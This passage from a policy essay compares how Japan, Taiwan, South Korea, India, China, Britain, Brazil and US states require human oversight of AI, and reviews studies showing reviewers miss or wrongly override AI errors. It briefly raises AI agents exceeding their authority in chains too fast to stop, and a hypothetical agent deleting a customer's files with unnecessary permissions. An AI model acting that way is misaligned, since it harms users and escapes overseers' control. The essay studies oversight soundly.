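4. Look for gaps in existing rules and choose measures to fill them.

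Three of the risks concern human control. One is over-reliance, such as following medical or financial advice from AI without checking it. Another is the loss of human autonomy when people hand important decisions to AI. The third is an AI agent that exceeds its authority, possibly setting off a chain of actions among several agents that moves too quickly for people to stop.

The third step avoids a weakness in South Korea's law, under which a loan officer's involvement can help a lender argue that its model isn't high-impact. In Taiwan the ministry makes the assessment. It rates a model high-risk if the model could seriously harm people's basic rights or property, and it must ignore the effect of existing rules and technical safeguards until the fourth step. The loan officer's involvement therefore probably wouldn't lower the rating.

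Under the Act, a high-risk rating means the ministry must require warnings or instructions, make clear who is liable, and set up remedies, compensation or insurance. It may also require measures such as impact assessments, outside audits, record-keeping or prior approval. If a use threatens interests such as life or national security and current technology can't control the risk, the ministry must restrict or ban it under the laws it administers.

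The suggested measures do not include human supervision, even though over-reliance and loss of autonomy are among the risks. The list of measures is not exhaustive, so a health ministry could still require a doctor to confirm an AI diagnosis if its own laws allowed this. But another ministry could respond to the same risk with a warning label. Under the framework, ministries should also consider what society loses by not using AI, which may make the label more attractive.

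### How guidance gains force

A government can use procurement to turn guidance into a requirement for its suppliers. A supplier that promises human checks in a government contract can be held to that promise. In May 2025, Japan adopted a guideline on how its ministries buy and use generative AI, drawing on the AI Guidelines for Business. According to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026), the government approved an update in June 2026 that covers high-risk uses, chief AI officers and procurement rules. Taiwan's framework suggests a softer approach, in which ministries could favour private suppliers that adopt self-regulation.

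Some regulators base oversight requirements on existing statutes. SEBI's rule is one example. Another comes from Japan's health ministry, which advised in December 2018 that a doctor who uses AI still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for the final decision. The advice interprets a law that makes it a crime for anyone but a doctor to practise medicine, so a clinic that let software diagnose patients by itself would risk breaking that law. Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business now warns that using generative AI for professional work could break licensing laws.

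In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, barred judges in the state's lower courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Judges who break this policy face disciplinary action, so it is stricter in practice than the national guidelines.

Suppose a Japanese company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, and the customer sues for negligence. The customer could cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does, and point out that the agent had unnecessary permissions and nobody had to approve deletions. The company could answer that, by the annex's own terms, businesses aren't expected to carry out everything in it. A judge wouldn't have to follow the guidelines but might find them a convenient standard, especially if most of the company's competitors had adopted them.

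No well-known judgment in Japan, India or Taiwan treats these guidelines as the standard of care. For now, procurement and sector regulation give companies stronger reasons to comply than the prospect of a lawsuit.

### Speed against remedies

The best argument for guidance is that officials can correct it quickly. Japan's ministries published the first version of their guidelines in April 2024 and have revised it three times since. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) notes that they treat the guidelines as a "living document". The ministries added guidance on AI agents without having to wait for parliament, but left detailed advice on systems that combine several agents for a later version.

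Guidance can also be more candid than a statute. It can recommend human oversight while acknowledging that humans will often be too slow to perform it, an admission a legislature could hardly include in a law that makes oversight a duty.

However, frequent additions make the guidance harder to use. The annex now runs to more than 190 pages, and a small company without lawyers to read it may never open it. Members of the expert groups that advised the ministries wanted it to remain usable for local governments and small businesses. The ministries planned a short user's guide and a chatbot to help readers find the relevant passages.

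The little evidence available on uptake suggests that it is uneven. The ministries' outline of the annex (2026) lists ten companies and one city as examples of good AI governance, among them Fujitsu, IBM and Kobe. All of them agreed to be examples, so the list is weak evidence about other organisations. A voluntary G7 reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI began in February 2025. By March 2026, 25 organisations had filed reports, nine of them Japanese.

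In the Reserve Bank of India committee's survey of 612 financial institutions, about a fifth were using or developing AI. In a smaller survey, only about a third of respondents had any board-level oversight of AI, and about a quarter had a formal process for dealing with AI incidents. Both surveys came before the committee's recommendations, so they show how much the recommendations had to change but not whether the recommendations worked.

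The more serious objection is that guidance gives people no remedy when a company doesn't follow it. If a Japanese employer's software rejects an applicant and nobody reads the application, the employer has ignored the advice on notice, human judgment and explanation. The applicant can complain to the employer, but neither the AI Promotion Act nor the guidelines give applicants a right to human review or empower an authority to order one. The applicant would have to find a breach of another law, such as the rules on discrimination or personal data, and might not know that software was involved.

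## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems

Japan's ministries expect that people will often be too slow to monitor AI agents. Most oversight laws, however, are written on the assumption that a person involved in the process will notice and correct the system's mistakes.

Reviewers can fail by trusting a system too much or by overriding an output that was right. Excessive trust, known as automation bias, can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Psychologists call a general reluctance to take advice from software *algorithm aversion*. Laws against rubber-stamping address only automation bias, but bad overrides are also common, at least among judges and recruiters.

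### Green's argument

Green's survey of 41 policies, which found three approaches to oversight, is the basis for a broader argument:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a human oversees them.
2. That condition protects people only if the human can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Most research suggests that humans can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves the harm in place while making the algorithm look safe.
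5. An agency should have to show that oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

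Green doubts that any of the three approaches gets people to check the systems' output. Rules on "solely" automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping. Where the law leaves officials discretion, they often override good advice and follow bad advice. "Meaningful" oversight requires reviewers to understand the system, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. More fundamentally, agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

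Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who use it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, but the investigators hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was accurate and fair, and that the decision didn't depend too heavily on individual judgment. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first in laboratory experiments with laypeople and later with the staff who would use it. It would also plan how to monitor the staff afterwards.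 The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Oversight would be presumed ineffective until the agency had evidence that it works.

Most of this depends on the third step, and Green was writing in 2021. Several later studies tested professionals.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task, such as adding up numbers.

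About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided without either model favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men.

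The participants often overrode the model without removing its bias. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. They would still have scored well under a law that measured oversight by how often people disagree with the software.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. They also earned money in the experiment for picking strong performers but not for being fair, so an employer that rewarded fairness might get better results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their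 performance and possible biases.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the 44 received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% and those with flawed ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

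All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they had more than 12 minutes per case. The training and time were not enough to ensure that they caught the AI's errors. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it can't show how much worse they would have done. It also had no comparison group working without AI.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. An American state that reserves a decision for a licensed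 doctor therefore gets a better reviewer, but that doctor may still miss half of the errors.

Showing reviewers how reliable an AI system's suggestions are likely to be may help them catch its errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

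Doctors in real clinics don't always defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

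### Judges who override risk scores

Many American courts give bail judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override the algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they estimated this using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges.

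Overrides made the results worse for 90% of the judges. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports a sample of only 62 judges, so this group is about six people. They were no more experienced than their colleagues but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on facts that the algorithm didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges also used outside information, but chose it badly. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant had been arrested for a violent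 crime.

A score can still influence judges who often override it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges who release someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

### Child protection workers who improved on the score

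The best evidence in favour of human judgment comes from a county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial there with 4,681 children. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care, but only for some families.

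Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. A broader index of harm also fell, but the drop was only just statistically significant.

The teams didn't choose which families to investigate by score alone. The algorithm summarised a family's history but had no information about the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to what had changed in the family. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases.

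This trial tested the effect of giving human workers an algorithm, rather than the effect of adding human oversight to an algorithm. State law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills modelled one. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the score did.

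### When review raises the error rate

Suppose software decides 10,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 40% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions.

- The software makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 200, which leaves 300.
- The software gets 9,500 decisions right. The reviewer overturns 285 of them.
- The final total is 585 errors, or 5.85%.

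Review has made the results worse because there are 19 correct decisions that reviewers could overturn for every error they could catch. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct decisions overturned, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review raises the error rate whenever (1 − *e*)*f* is greater than *ec*.

If a system gets 5% of decisions wrong and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer overturns more than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. The table shows the same reviewer paired with different software.

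| Software's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.57% | Impossible, even at 100% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 57% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 12% |

This reviewer helps only if the software is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If an operator improved the software so that it was wrong less often than that, the same reviewer would do more harm than good.

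The reviewer overturned 485 decisions, almost exactly the number of errors the software made, but only 200 of those overrides were correct. Someone who saw only the override rate wouldn't know that most overrides were wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

Human review can be worthwhile even when it introduces more errors than it corrects, because some errors do more harm than others. If all 10,000 decisions were refusals of medical treatment, review would reduce the number of patients wrongly refused from 500 to 300 but lead to 285 unnecessary treatments. That would reduce the total harm if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.43 times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, which is often the case in medicine. This is a good reason for American states to require clinicians to review denials but not approvals.

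The effect of review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. If 30% of the people who complain were wrongly refused, the same reviewer would cut the error rate among them to 20.1%. Checking only complaints, or only the software's low-confidence outputs, can therefore help even when checking every case does harm, but it leaves errors in the other cases uncorrected.

### How far Green's argument holds

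The studies of recruiters, doctors and judges support Green's claim that a typical reviewer is unreliable, but they don't show that oversight has to fail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have the power to avert the harm, know when and how to do so, be in control of their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. The doctors in Pakistan had the power to intervene but didn't recognise the errors. The recruiters had been warned about the bias but had no financial reason to correct it. Green accepts that better design might help, but says it is an open question how much.

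Another reply is that bad overrides are a reason to let the algorithm decide alone, which Green doesn't want. Green answers that many decisions involve more than prediction, and that humans should make highly discretionary decisions alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps. The Colorado trial is research of that kind, and it favoured using the algorithm. But its most useful evidence came from real cases, so requiring laboratory proof first might have delayed a tool that protected children.

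The claim that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable is plausible but harder to test. Green supports it with cases such as *Loomis*, in which the court had doubts about the score but accepted it because judges kept their discretion. Such cases don't show how many systems courts and agencies would have rejected without that reassurance.

Green's proposal to test oversight is stronger than the pessimism behind it, because testing makes sense even if oversight sometimes works. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) also argued that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for making such tests compulsory in the EU.

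### Which legal requirements the evidence supports

| Requirement | What the studies suggest |
|---|---|
| Authority to override | Necessary, but most bail judges used it badly |
| Independent information | The best supported, if the information is relevant and the reviewer uses it well |
| Training | A 20-hour course didn't prevent automation bias; its benefit is unmeasured |
| Time | Twelve minutes per case wasn't enough for the doctors; no study here compared different amounts |
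| Measured override rates | Misleading unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right |

The case for giving reviewers independent information favours rules like California's for health insurers, which require the clinician to consider the patient's own history, and Colorado's, which require a reviewer to consider primary evidence. It also favours Japan's suggestion that reviewers work out their own reasons before approving the AI's assessment. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they reached a preliminary decision before seeing its advice.

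A minimum review time would at least prevent sign-offs as fast as those alleged at Cigna, but legislators would have to guess how long it should be. Better displays aren't a safe substitute for time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

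Regulators could ask operators to mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work, then count how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs they overturn. This would be more useful than measuring an override rate. None of the rules described so far clearly requires it. The American OMB memo comes closest, since it requires agencies to assess as well as train the people who work with high-impact AI.

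Much of what the laws require remains untested. These studies concern people who judge one case at a time, usually before the decision takes effect. They provide little evidence about South Korea's supervisors, who watch a whole system and can stop it, or about British reviewers, who reopen a decision after a complaint and may have new evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on AI generally, where most work is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. To learn whether a named supervisor or an emergency stop prevents harm, a legislature would have to collect evidence from operators itself.

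## Rights for the affected person or duties for the operator

In 2021, American proposals for regulating AI dealt mostly with whole systems and with what operators should do in advance. Kaminski and Urban argued that people should have a right to contest individual decisions in addition to the operators' duties. The two conceptions of oversight are therefore compatible, but they rest on different views of how errors are discovered. A legislature that relies on only one will miss errors that the other would catch.

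### The case for a right to contest

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that people have a right to be an exception to data-driven rules. A model that is accurate about a group can still be wrong about one of its members. In the paper's loan scoring example, one model may give higher scores to applicants with families or use their postcode, while another does neither, so the same person can pass under one model and fail under the other.

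Suppose a nurse has just moved to a new country and has no credit history there. If applicants without one do default more often, a supervisor who checks the model's averages will find nothing wrong, but the nurse can show the bank records of ten years of repayments abroad.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a strong and a weak version of another argument, based on dignity. In the strong version, a machine's decision reduces a person to their data, so a human's presence alone shows respect. In the weak version, the human matters because they can listen, consider the circumstances and give reasons. Brazil's automated review could never satisfy the strong version, even if it corrected every error. The weak version is more convincing, because a bored employee who refuses a loan in ten seconds hardly shows the applicant more respect than software does.

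Some evidence suggests that people care whether a human or a machine makes a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate as AI's role in it grew, but the source of the data mattered far more to them.

Some writers hold that efficiency can't justify giving up a hearing. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to surrender basic rights, even if they would be better off by a utilitarian calculation. For example, a bank might offer cheaper loans to customers who waive human review. Most would gain, but the poorest would find the offer hardest to refuse.

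Kaminski and Urban classify contest rights along two axes, from precise rules to loose standards and from procedure to substance. A 30-day deadline is a rule, while a duty to hold a "reasonable" review is a standard. A procedural right would give a rejected loan applicant a second review, while a substantive right would also specify when the challenge must succeed, for instance if the bank ignored foreign repayments. The rights in Colorado, California, Britain and Brazil are mostly procedural, so a bank can comply with them and still refuse the loan.

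### The case for duties on the operator

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It automatically sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015, and about 85% of those labels were false, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that put the error rate at 93%. Both sources give an error rate of about 44% when humans worked with the system, though the two groups of cases may have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that human involvement reduced errors. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding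 of fraud, but at a 44% error rate, human review of all 40,195 claims would still have led to about 17,700 false accusations.

In the Psyche essay, the legal scholar Aziz Huq uses MiDAS to distinguish the complaint that the agency got a particular person's facts wrong from the complaint that it used a badly made tool on everyone. Huq wants the law to focus on the tool, through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, and to make designers justify their choices against the best available technology.

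Huq objects to individual appeals for two main reasons. First, research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 suggests that human review of statistical predictions tends to add mistakes. Second, appeals favour people with money and education. When Britain replaced its 2020 school-leaving exams with predicted grades, critics alleged that the predictions favoured wealthier schools. Richer families would have been better able to appeal a low grade, and no family would have had a reason to appeal a grade that was too high.

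This objection is stronger for university places than for loans. University places are limited, so a richer student who wins an appeal may displace someone else. A bank that corrects one refusal doesn't normally have to refuse another customer. Unequal access to appeals would still leave more errors uncorrected among the poor, but that is a reason to add audits rather than remove appeals.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly flagged thousands of people for fraud, also supports placing duties on the operator. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) argues in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that the fault was visible only in overall patterns, such as the disproportionate effect on foreigners. Ranchordas (2024) writes that many citizens can't exercise their rights or contest decisions on equal terms, although many Dutch scholars responded to the scandal by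 calling for a more individualised and human approach.

A weakness of operator control is that the operator may benefit from the errors. The Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS. Human intervention can also cause the harm. Humans were fully in control of the health code system in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, when officials deliberately gave red codes to hundreds of people to stop them from travelling to protest about a financial scandal.

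### Nine jobs for a human

Crootof and colleagues think legislators often add a human without deciding what role that person should play. They identify nine possible roles, which the last column of the table applies to a bank employee who takes ten seconds to confirm a refusal.

| Role | Purpose | Can the employee do it in ten seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt the result to the circumstances | Hardly |
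| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Only with authority to stop it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | Only by inventing them afterwards |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person | Hardly |
| Accountability | Take responsibility | Yes, perhaps unfairly |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | By ten seconds |
| Warm body | Keep a human in work | Yes |
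| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Only by talking to the applicant |

Giving someone the accountability role can be especially unfair. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its navigation system let sailors transfer steering control without realising it, and showed who was steering in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for the technology is known to have faced consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that British and EU law focuses on arrangements that may not achieve their aims, and warns against scapegoating people who couldn't have prevented a failure.

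Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system. American railway rules already do this by requiring designers of automatic train control to limit how much information operators have to process, allow for their imperfect memory and keep them aware of what is happening. These requirements are much more specific than a general duty of human supervision, though regulators can justify their cost more easily for trains than for store cards.

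### Noticing errors, paying for review and acting in time

Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year. If 5% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, 30 people get their loans and 970 don't. The share of errors corrected is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, so even a very high success rate corrects few errors if few people appeal.

The families suing UnitedHealth also allege that very few patients appeal, though most appeals succeed. None of the rules described so far clearly requires lenders to publish how many refused applicants ask for a review or how many succeed, so nobody can easily calculate these rates for loans.

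Complaints can still reveal a fault that affects many people. If 5% of the 300 applicants with a foreign credit history complained, there would be about 15 complaints. An employee who read all 15 would probably see the pattern, but 15 employees who read one each might not. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that individual challenges can expose systemic errors and help improve systems. This seems right if someone compares the complaints and has authority to change the model.

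The two approaches also divide the burden differently. Under a right to contest, the applicant spends time collecting documents and the bank pays only when somebody complains, so the bank saves money by making complaints tedious. A duty to supervise costs the bank money even if nobody complains, but customers rarely see whether it supervises well, so it may be tempted to do the minimum.

Timing matters most when an operator can't undo the harm. Kaminski and Urban concede that contestation may come too late for some harms. For example, a British bank usually has a month to answer, which may be too long for a nurse who needs the loan within two weeks to buy a flat.

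A right to contest can, however, apply before the decision. Ferrari Zumbini describes an Austrian safeguard under which a person can halt an automated procedure in public administration and ask for a human assessment. This would help the nurse more than a later appeal. But the nurse would have to know about the procedure in time, and a person who doesn't expect a refusal has little reason to halt it.

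### A loan refused in ten seconds

Suppose a private bank's model gives the nurse a low score and recommends a refusal. An employee sees the score and confirms the refusal after ten seconds without opening the file. The bank used no health data or other specially protected data.

| Place | Does a rule apply? | What must a human do? | What can the nurse demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Probably, under both statutes, but the bank may not be an operator under the AI Basic Act | Supervise the model and be able to stop it, if the bank is an operator | An explanation, a review, or that the bank drop the decision or redo it with a human, with exceptions |
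| China | Probably for an explanation; uncertain for the right to refuse | Nothing specified | An explanation, and perhaps that the bank not rely on the automated decision |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Yes | Reconsider the case on request, if commercially reasonable | An explanation, correction of wrong data and a human review |
| California (from January 2027) | Only if the data isn't exempt under financial-privacy law | Decide by hand after an opt-out, or hear an appeal | Notice, information about the decision, and an opt-out or appeal |
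| United Kingdom | Probably | Intervene on request | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
| Brazil | Unclear | Nothing; software may do the review | The criteria behind the decision, subject to trade secrets, and a review |

The uncertainty in South Korea, China and Brazil has different causes. In Korea, ten seconds is probably too little to count as real involvement, but the bank may not count as an operator. Park (2026) explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry's detailed rules moved the focus of protection from "affected persons" to "users", who include companies further down the supply chain. A bank that buys a model could therefore be one of the parties the rules protect from its developer. The presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments to the Act to fix such problems.

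The Chinese bank can argue that the employee's click means software didn't make the decision alone. Even if that argument fails, the right may be hard to use. Ferrari Zumbini reports no case in which a Chinese citizen obtained information in court about an algorithm used by a public authority. That finding doesn't cover private banks, but it suggests that the law's text alone is a poor guide to what the nurse would get.

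In Brazil, the bank could make the same argument about the employee's click. A court could reject it because the employee added nothing to the decision, but even then the nurse might get only an automated review.

The nurse probably has the strongest position in Britain today, because the law there is in force and requires human intervention on request. From January, Colorado's act will define the reviewer's work more precisely, but the nurse won't be able to sue under it if the bank ignores the request. The nurse would be worse off in India than in any of the six. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares five data-protection statutes, lists no right concerning automated decisions in India's.

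Of the provisions in the table, only South Korea's would require anyone to supervise the model itself. If the bank isn't an operator, then in all six places it could be up to the nurse to discover the problem with foreign credit histories.

### When better human review removes rights

Suppose the bank responds to criticism by giving the employee twenty minutes for each file, proper training and the authority to approve loans. The employee reads the nurse's file but, influenced by the low score, still refuses the loan.

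In Britain and California, the nurse would lose the rights in the table because a human would be meaningfully involved in the decision. The same would happen under South Korea's data-protection statute, and the employee's careful review would also help the bank argue that its model isn't high-impact AI. The nurse would also lose the right to refuse under Chinese law, and a Brazilian court would be much less likely to call the decision solely automated.

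In Colorado, the nurse would keep the right to an explanation and a review unless the bank could prove that the score played only a trivial part. Canada's directive for federal departments would still apply, because it covers systems that only assist an official. Under the American laws on medical insurance, an insurer would comply by having a careful reviewer.

One can reasonably argue that good human review of an application should remove the applicant's right to another review, because a person has already considered the application and a second review costs money. Before banks used models, applicants refused by a loan officer didn't normally have a right to have another officer check the decision.

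However, the British and Californian laws also remove the right to an explanation, which is harder to defend. An applicant can't see whether the employee spent ten seconds or twenty minutes on the review, and without an explanation has little chance of discovering that the employee just clicked to approve the decision. A better rule would base the right to an explanation on how much the software influenced the decision, and let careful human involvement affect only the right to another review.

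Companies also design products around such thresholds. Crootof and colleagues cite an American statute that exempts some medical software from approval as a medical device if a health professional can review its recommendations. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, its team worked with officials to make sure it qualified as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. This was lawful and may have produced a better tool. But the exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to do, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the warnings carefully.

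Human involvement can also protect the operator in court. According to Crootof and colleagues, successful challenges to government algorithms in the United States have mostly been about procedure, and having a human involved weakens procedural claims. Baum and Laux point out that a person who merely confirms each output is formally in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight. Someone who monitors a lending model and can stop it may provide more, even without approving individual loans.

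### Laws that use both

South Korea has both rights for affected people and duties for operators in force, in separate statutes. Brazil's AI bill and Australia's abandoned guardrails would have combined them in a single instrument, and the American OMB memo does so for federal agencies. The EU's AI Act places duties on operators and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, Article 86 also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Because that right depends on the system's role, a careful employee's involvement in the decision doesn't automatically remove it.

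Rights for the affected person and duties for the operator conflict when a law withdraws one because the other applies, as South Korea's data-protection statute does. They can also compete for staff. A bank with four trained reviewers can have them answer complaints or search for patterns, and the complaints will usually come first if they have a deadline and the search does not.

Otherwise, monitoring and complaints complement each other, because monitoring can find people who never complain and complaints can reveal facts that aren't in the data. But none of the laws described so far clearly requires an operator to connect the two. If the nurse wins a review because the model ignored foreign repayments, the bank has to reconsider the nurse's application, but it doesn't clearly have to look for the other 299 people, even though it now knows what went wrong.

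One way to close this gap is to let groups contest a system. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of this right and would treat affected groups as rights holders instead of merely consulting them. A group would need access to the bank's records, and the bank would resist sharing them on grounds of privacy and trade secrecy. With those records, an association of migrant workers could ask the bank to recheck all 300 refusals, including the refusals of people who never knew software had scored them.
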